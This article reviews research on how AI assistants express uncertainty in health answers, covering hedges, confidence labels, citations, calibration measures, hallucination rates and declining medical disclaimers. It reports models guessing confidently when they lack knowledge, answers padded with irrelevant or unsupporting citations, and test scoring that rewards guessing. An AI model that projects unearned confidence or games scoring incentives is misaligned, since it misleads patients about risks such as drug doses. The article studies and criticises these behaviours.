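Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total. If readers are on average 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, that group has an error of 0.30. An ECE of 0 means that readers' average confidence matches the share of right answers in every group.

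The discrimination gap concerns the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is close to what discernment measures. The researchers measured this ability with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations. In the second, another 179 read explanations that the researchers had told the models to word as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The table compares the usual wording with wording that matched the model's confidence.

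| | Model's own confidence | Readers, usual wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the usual wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers. When the wording matched the model's confidence, the gap between readers and the model in telling right answers from wrong ones shrank by a third to two thirds, depending on the model. Readers' confidence also moved closer to the true accuracy, and with GPT-4o it ended up better calibrated than the model's own confidence scores.

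The true improvements are probably somewhat smaller. No participant used an assistant that matched its words to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated one by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and they chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. With GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, which is lower than the 0.694 in the table but still better than with the usual wording.

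Knowing when to doubt the model didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which may be why doubt improved their answers. A hedge in a health chatbot is therefore likely to help most if the user can check the answer elsewhere, such as with a pharmacist or on a good website.

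### Longer explanations sound surer

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind was a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with a bare statement, and most confident when the explanation was long.

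The longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical evidence favoured there being no difference. Sundar's rule of thumb that length means strength seems to apply here, at least to readers without expertise. The result also makes it more likely that length explains some of the high ratings of chatbots' medical replies. A designer who adds a hedge and then three paragraphs of explanation may undo part of the hedge's effect.

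### Do assistants hedge when they should?

Models rarely hedge unless prompted to, and a hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested several LLMs and found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Still, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. These figures imply that the models hedged about 17% of their answers. A reader who rejected all the hedged answers would lower the share of wrong answers only from about 44% to 40%.

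Some of the questions in that test left out necessary context, which helps explain the high error rates. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions and mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of them. Similarly, a patient who describes a headache without saying how suddenly it began would benefit from being told that the answer depends on the onset.

An assistant that never mentions its confidence may also sound very confident. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on answers that express certainty.

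### The same hedge, read differently

Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if it doesn't mean roughly the same thing to the assistant and the reader, and people disagree widely about probability words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) draws on an older study in which the middle half of readers placed "likely" between 55% and 85%. A patient who takes "likely" to mean 55% would consider a "likely" diagnosis only slightly more probable than not, while one who takes it to mean 85% might stop looking for other causes.

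Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though most English speakers would struggle to explain the difference. Plainly stated doubt did reduce reliance, which fell to 4% for answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

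A designer can avoid some of this by limiting a model to a few uncertainty words, chosen for how people interpret them. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), readers agree well enough on "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them as a standard scale. The model in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses hedges chosen from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 such expressions. Percentages would be more precise, but people often misread those too.

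People can also interpret hedges differently in different languages. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the openings of AI replies to hard geography questions, in English and another language, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in everyday Japanese, so people may discount it as politeness. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't make its users less likely to rely on wrong answers. They relied on its strongly confident replies 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English, and those replies were wrong slightly more often in Japanese.

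Readers can also miss a hedge. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, participants generally rated the chatbot as confident whether its phrasing was confident or tentative. Steyvers and colleagues found that hedges had strong effects, but theirs stated the doubt outright in the first few words. A tentative tone spread through a fluent paragraph is probably much easier to overlook.

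### Lost right answers and lost customers

When an AI's answer is right, a hedge that readers notice can make them less likely to answer correctly. In Kim and colleagues' impersonal group, people answered 94.8% of questions correctly when the AI gave a right answer without a hedge, and 83.1% when it hedged a right answer. In the first-person group, the drop was only about 3 points. In both groups, hedging improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong more than it reduced their accuracy when the AI was right, but the AI was wrong half the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, losing 12 points on its right answers would far outweigh gaining 15 points on its wrong ones, unless it hedged mainly when it was wrong.

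Withholding doubtful answers has the same problem as hedging them, but worse, because readers can still check a hedged answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to discard over half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

But people may check less if they think the assistant has done the checking for them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing how uncertain an LLM was about particular relations within its answer made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Showing uncertainty about individual words and word fragments made them agree with the AI more. Kim and colleagues instead studied hedges at the start of a reply, and their first-person group searched more often when a reply had one (34.1% of hedged replies, compared with 23.0% of the others). People may see detailed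 signals as thorough enough to replace a search, but take "I'm not sure" as a reason to do one.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges if users prefer confident assistants, but the evidence for that preference is thin. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made people want to use the system less, but impersonal ones didn't. In a student thesis co-written by Argot, 24 people considered a chatbot more competent when it expressed certainty. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes, because developers train LLMs on people's choices between answers, and people tend to choose long, detailed ones.

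By contrast, in a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, an LLM that expressed a medium level of uncertainty did better on every measure than one that expressed a high or low level, regardless of its accuracy. This should reassure companies that worry about losing customers. But if a modest hedge makes an assistant seem honest whether or not it is accurate, a company could hedge every answer a little and gain users' trust without earning it. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected something similar, including one who thought the AI hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

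People might eventually learn to correct for this. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can learn from repeated experience to reinterpret an AI's expressions of confidence, adjusting both how much weight they give them and how much they trust the AI overall. But they learn from seeing where the AI was wrong, and many patients never find out whether the advice they followed was correct.

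## Confidence labels, percentages and sources beside the answer

An assistant can also keep its wording unchanged and show how reliable an answer is with a label such as "high confidence", a percentage or a row of links beside it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such displays on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one question to a chatbot and its answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was about the care of a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

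The correct answer about labetalol gave a usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and an upper limit of 2,400 mg a day. The wrong one gave a starting dose of 500 mg and said that some patients need up to 7,400 mg a day. The wording was otherwise the same, including a closing recommendation to consult a healthcare professional, so a reader who didn't already know the dose had almost no way to tell whether the answer was correct.

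Some participants saw only the answer. The rest also saw one of five indicators:

- a small label under the answer, reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons plus a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

In the last group, some people read that the fivefold overdose was the "widely accepted" recommendation.

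### A label counted for as much as the truth

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate". Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw a confidence level, showing a high level instead of a low one raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77, and so did showing a correct answer instead of an incorrect one.

The label had a small effect on ratings, but it is more worrying that an answer's correctness also had little effect. On average, people rated wrong answers more than halfway from "partially" to "mostly" accurate. They rated medical answers (3.60) lower than gardening (3.73) and physics answers (3.75), whether the answers were right or wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions, but they did not detect a difference between topics in how much the confidence level affected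 accuracy ratings.

The type of indicator explained only about 0.2% of the variation in perceived accuracy, and no two types differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. But this comparison understates the influence of confidence labels, because each average combines people who saw a high level with people who saw a low one, and the two levels push ratings in opposite directions. The plain source icons had no discouraging version, which may be why they had the highest average, 3.79.

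The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the kind of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. This is unsurprising, since someone who knows that a dose is wrong no longer needs a label. But it's not very reassuring either, because a patient at home isn't shown the correct dose afterwards.

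Trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high confidence level and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one, averaged over right and wrong answers. The researchers take this as a reason for assistants to err on the side of showing low confidence. However, the high level may have raised trust at the start, so it had further to fall. Too many low labels would also make people doubt good answers, as badly placed hedges do.

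### What an honest label might add

The researchers assigned the confidence level without regard to whether the answer was correct, so, like the randomly placed "I'm not sure" hedges, it gave no information about accuracy. The experiment shows that people respond to a label, but it does not show whether a label that matched the answer's accuracy would improve their judgement.

The effect of the confidence level on perceived accuracy didn't differ detectably between right and wrong answers, so we can roughly estimate perceived accuracy from the published averages by adding this effect to the effect of the answer being right or wrong.

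| How the assistant places its labels | Rating of right answers | Rating of wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, as in the experiment | 3.77 | 3.62 | 0.15 |
| High on every right answer, low on every wrong one | 3.85 | 3.54 | 0.31 |
| Low on every right answer, high on every wrong one | 3.70 | 3.69 | 0.01 |

On these figures, a perfect label would double people's discernment from a very low starting point, and a label that was always wrong would eliminate it. Real labels would fall in between. People might also take a label more seriously after seeing it prove right many times, but these participants saw only one label.

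*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* comes closer to testing a real label, because it displayed the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Its 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of replies from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole reply, shown as a bar. They got 61.7% of the questions right, compared with 65.7% for people who saw no uncertainty score, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores for separate words or steps of reasoning didn't improve accuracy either.

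The single score did make people less sure of their own answers (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25) but no more accurate, as one would expect if the scores were poor. The researchers didn't select replies for the quality of their scores, and they note that models are often overconfident when wrong. They also balanced the questions for both correctness and uncertainty, which may have made the scores of little use for telling good replies from bad ones. The result is therefore evidence against displaying whatever score a model produces, not against displaying good scores.

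### What does "85% confident" mean?

Even an accurate confidence score helps only if people understand it. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about designs like these. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several switched between meanings during the interview.

The table lists the interviewees' interpretations and what a patient might conclude from each if the correct labetalol answer were marked 85%.

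| What the reader thinks 85% means | What the reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% risk that the dose is wrong |
| The share of the answer that is right | Some detail is wrong, but perhaps not the dose |
| How closely the answer follows its source | The dose is probably what the website says |
| Proof that the AI has already checked | There is no need to look it up |

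The last interpretation is the most dangerous, because people who hold it treat a warning as a reason not to check. One interviewee said that a very confident answer meant "you double-checked, you verified". Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each interpretation is, but they do show that a percentage alone is ambiguous. A label could avoid some of this ambiguity by stating its meaning, for example "about 85 of 100 answers marked like this are right".

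Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, people trusted the chatbot less when it showed percentages than when it showed simple labels (p = .033). Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since a reliability signal should make trust more accurate rather than increase it. But these results suggest that designers can't choose an indicator by asking people which one they like.

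Warren and colleagues propose explaining where a confidence score comes from, but this may not change how people respond to the score. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice that came with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. All three groups were about equally confident in their decisions. The AI's certainty affected their confidence most. On a 7-point scale, they were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high rather than low, but only about 0.14 points more confident when the advice was right rather than wrong.

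Another option is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer, as one of the interviewees suggested. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search*, an experiment in which 4,927 US adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including adult vaccines and climate change. Orange highlighting marked text in which the AI had low confidence, and green marked high confidence. People trusted highlighted answers less than plain ones and were less willing to share them, even when green appeared alongside the orange.

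According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust whether confidence is high or low. The design doesn't support that conclusion, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. A few orange words may have made people doubt the rest of the answer, much as "I'm not sure" seemed to make people warier of a whole system. The experiment also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so some of the trust that people lost may have been undeserved.

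### Links that stay closed

People say they rely on sources more than on confidence scores. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a health question. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. Looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common. Almost everyone reported checking sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did.

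A link beside an answer lets people check it, and can also make it look as if someone has already checked it. One interviewee said that a link made it seem that the AI "actually went in and did research". If links raise trust mainly through their appearance, they will also raise trust in wrong answers.

Li and Aral found that reference links made people trust an AI answer more, and that the increase was about the same when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The increase wasn't statistically significant for questions on healthcare and vaccines, so it's unclear how far the result applies to medical answers.

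In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own. They rated their trust in its answers at 7.73 out of 10 when there were no citations, 8.10 when there was one and 8.17 when there were five. The researchers added the citations after the chatbot had finished its answer, either by searching Google for pages that seemed relevant to it or by randomly attaching pages from other people's questions.

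Participants moved the mouse over a citation number to reveal its web address in fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations, and they can have read the cited page for even fewer. Most of the extra trust must therefore have come from the presence of the citation numbers.

Ding and colleagues also report that people trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with relevant ones. This is hard to explain, because the two kinds of citation looked identical until someone checked, and people who had uncovered a random citation didn't trust later answers less. The gap may largely reflect chance differences between the groups. The analysis treated ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are.

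### When sources help

Sources can also work as their designers intend. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links or both. Unlike in the earlier study of "I'm not sure" hedges, which Kim also led, participants couldn't search the web and could check only Theta's links.

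| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a reliability signal should do. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

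These sources were unusually good. All the links were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the right answer. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% when they left the links closed and 19.5% when no links were shown. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Nearly two thirds of those who clicked still accepted the error.

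Adding sources reduced the number of people who accepted an error, but it also made participants as a whole more confident in their own answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised that confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. If the links were fabricated, people might still gain this confidence but lose the benefit of checking.

The best combination depends on how often the assistant is right. Sources alone protected people best against errors, but sources with an explanation led people to accept more right answers. Based on the rates in the table, adding the explanation to the sources produces more correct decisions once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. Most current assistants exceed that on ordinary factual questions.

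An explanation can also reveal an error. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). Because there were only three such questions, their subjects may explain part of the difference. Still, about 70% agreement is high when the evidence against an answer is in the same paragraph. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

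### Do the cited pages support the answer?

A source is useful as a reliability signal only if the cited page supports what the assistant wrote. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) checked this for four assistants in the second half of 2025. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, 20 of them on health, and asked the assistants about them, sometimes as a fact-checker and sometimes as a person who believed the claim. They split each reply into factual statements and had another LLM, Llama 3.3, compare these with extracts from the cited pages.

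| | Statements that cited pages supported, all topics | Statements that cited pages supported, health | Average sources per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 85% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 86% | 20 |
| Perplexity | 86% | 89% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 74% | 77% | 8 |

Between 11% and 23% of the health statements lacked support, an average of one or two in a reply with ten factual statements. Writing as a believer rather than a fact-checker made little difference to these shares.

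A statement marked as unsupported may still be true. The cited page may not mention it, or Llama may have missed the relevant passage, since it was given only five short extracts for each statement. The audit may also overstate how often sources support the assistants' answers. Fact-checkers had already published articles about these claims, so good pages were easy to find. They may be harder to find for a patient's question about an unusual drug combination. And where a passage had no citation of its own, the researchers compared it with every page cited in the conversation, so a reader who opens only one link could find support less often.

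Source quality was a much smaller problem for health. Fewer than 0.4% of any assistant's health statements relied on sources that the researchers classed as not credible. The weakness was that the cited pages didn't always support the statements, which a reader can't judge from a respectable name or a long row of icons. GPT-5's 20 sources per conversation may look thorough, but few people will open them all to find the one or two unsupported statements.

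Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred designs that showed the relevant passage from the source, partly because it took less effort than opening a page. People would see the passage without having to press a button, as they did for the verification check in Liao and Sundar's experiment. If the passage "100 mg twice daily" stood beside an answer recommending 500 mg, a patient could see the mismatch without knowing anything about labetalol. The software would have to copy the passage directly from the page, because an LLM could misquote it.

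## Whether an assistant can tell when it is likely to be wrong

Hedges and low-confidence labels help people find errors only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. To place them well, an assistant needs to estimate how reliable each of its answers is.

### Good calibration can hide a useless signal

Steyvers and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a health assistant gave 100 answers and stated its confidence in each, calculating its ECE would mean grouping the answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those gaps, with larger groups counting for more.

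| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13. The assistant's confidence roughly matches its accuracy when it is unsure, but is too high when it sounds sure.

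Suppose a second assistant also gets 63 of the 100 answers right, but states 63% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, but its stated confidence doesn't help a patient tell which answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration using the example of a weather forecaster, and the same problem arises there. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

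A third assistant states 99% confidence in its 63 right answers and 90% in its 37 wrong ones. The table also gives each assistant's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Always 63% | 0 | 0.50 |
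| 99% if right, 90% if wrong | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The third assistant has the worst calibration, but its confidence ratings are the most useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its developer could fix the calibration by relabelling every "90%" as "probably wrong". Relabelling would not help the second assistant, because it gives all its answers the same confidence. A patient therefore needs separation to choose which answers to check, and calibration to decide whether a 10% risk of error is acceptable.

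Relabelling also has to use questions from the subject the score will be used for. In *Wrong with Confidence*, five LLMs got 57.4% of their answers to specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% for general knowledge. Nearly half of the specialist questions tested clinical knowledge. A score that a developer has adjusted using trivia could easily be too high for questions about medicines.

### Three ways to estimate confidence

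One method uses the probabilities that an LLM gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Steyvers and colleagues could read these directly when the answer was a single letter. The method is harder to apply to ordinary prose, because a low probability may reflect a choice between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" rather than doubt about the diagnosis.

Later training can also make these probabilities less trustworthy. According to OpenAI's charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4, an older model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Outside developers also can't always see the probabilities. The cloud service that the *Wrong with Confidence* team used returned none.

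Another method is to ask the model how sure it is, or whether its answer is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did for trivia. Across both methods, the confidence scores in their study distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Theory gives some reason to expect a self-check to work. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from its initial training generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid, so judging is the easier task. But the false statements in their proof are random, whereas a model checking its own answer has to catch a mistake that was plausible enough for it to generate.

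Telling a model to answer only if it knows is less dependable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Unprompted hedges also predict errors poorly, with an AUC of only 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence*.

The three birthdays also illustrate the third method, which is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes how a model that lacks the knowledge to answer may give incompatible answers on different attempts. The method needs no access to probabilities, but each answer takes several times as much computation, and software has to determine whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

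Comparing a model's repeated answers won't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five of its answers agreed with each other, though the correct answer is 1. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and posted fake studies of it online. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports that chatbots were presenting it as real within weeks, even though one paper stated that it was made up. A chatbot that had absorbed those studies might describe bixonimania the same way every time.

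None of these methods guarantees a useful signal on medical questions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw GPT-4o-mini's own uncertainty score beside its medical answers became less confident but no more accurate. Before showing a score, a developer would have to measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones (its AUC) on the questions patients ask.

### How often current models guess

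A model that can estimate its confidence still has to act on the estimate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models do so with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields that include health and law. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's description of the current version, gives this formula:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

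The rate excludes questions the model got right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

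A company's own "hallucination rate" can be very different from an outside measurement. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. OpenAI probably counted errors as a share of all answers and used easier questions.

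The table splits 100 AA-Omniscience questions by outcome. For Claude Opus 5.5, the split follows from its hallucination rate and its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures are rounded.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
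| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Opus gives the most correct answers, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Argon leaves half of the questions without a full answer, and almost all the answers it does give are right. For someone who can't check, an answer from Argon is therefore more useful than one from Opus.

The exact rates depend on the questions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Argon scored 15% on the previous version of the test and 4% after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The questions are deliberately hard, so an ordinary question about a common medicine should produce far fewer errors. But the gap between the companies is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

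A model can guess less often without getting fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of right answers rose by 4 points. The rate of guessing then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were current or former OpenAI employees, argue that models keep guessing partly because of the tests that developers compete on. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining, so it scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

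They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Declining always scores 0, so a model gains by answering only if its confidence exceeds the target. The table shows the expected score for four levels of confidence.

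| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In health, how confident an assistant should be before it answers depends on the harm an error could do. An assistant that is 80% sure which pillow helps a stiff neck can answer, but one that is 80% sure of a labetalol dose should decline or send the patient to a pharmacist. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set penalties for wrong answers by real-world harm, because harm varies with the question and the user. That is true of a general test, but the developer of a health assistant could at least require more confidence for answers about doses and emergencies than for advice about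 sleep.

Artificial Analysis's net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 50%. By that measure, Carbon scores 54, Opus 48 and Argon 46. If the score deducted nine points for each wrong answer, Argon would come first with about 29 points, Carbon would have about 16, and Opus would fall to about −90. A model that leads the published ranking may therefore not be the best choice for questions about medicines.

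The arithmetic is indisputable, but it's less certain how much of the guessing it explains. Developers know about the problem and can train against it, as Google evidently did with Argon. *Wrong with Confidence* offers some support. It tested five models on factual questions with a necessary detail removed. The models asked for the detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they answered, although their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

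Kalai and colleagues also explain which facts a model is likely to get wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, contrasts such one-off details with regularities like grammar, which a model can learn without error. This suggests that a health assistant will be most reliable on common conditions and least reliable on rare drug combinations, but will write equally well about both. A web search can supply the missing information only if a good page exists.

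### What audits of medical answers found

Cha describes a 2026 audit in *BMJ Open* in which chatbots rarely declined to answer. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Just over half of the 250 answers were acceptable. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, which declined to recommend anabolic steroids and suggested asking a medical professional about alternatives to chemotherapy.

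Reports differ on how many answers were dangerous. Cha says a fifth of the wrong answers were, or about a tenth of all answers, while Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, describes a fifth of all answers as "highly problematic". Both figures overstate the risk of asking an ordinary question, because Tiller chose subjects full of misinformation and designed the questions to stress-test the chatbots. The models are also long out of date. The near absence of refusals is harder to excuse, since an assistant should decline most often when questions are difficult.

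A second audit, in *JAMA Network Open*, suggests that declining to answer would help when a model doesn't yet have enough information. Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 cases based on a medical reference book, revealing the facts in stages as they would to a medical student. According to Cha, the models were wrong 80% of the time when they had little information and did well once they had more. The researchers concluded that LLMs "collapse prematurely into single answers", whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

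If that pattern holds for current models, an assistant could use how much the user has disclosed to help judge whether its answer is right, even without access to its own probabilities. When a user reports only abdominal pain, the assistant should ask a question or, at most, give a cautious answer.

### A disclaimer on every answer

Chatbots have largely stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers to health questions. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to 17 LLMs, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

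The starting point is uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor. They used the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any warning an app added. Still, the decline continued through every year they examined.

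Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer. Suppose an assistant gets 85 of 100 answers right and attaches the same disclaimer to all of them. A reader who knew the assistant's overall record would already expect 85% of the answers with a disclaimer to be right. The assistant's AUC is 0.5, like that of the assistant that always states 63%. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the correct labetalol answer and the fivefold overdose ended with the same advice to consult a professional.

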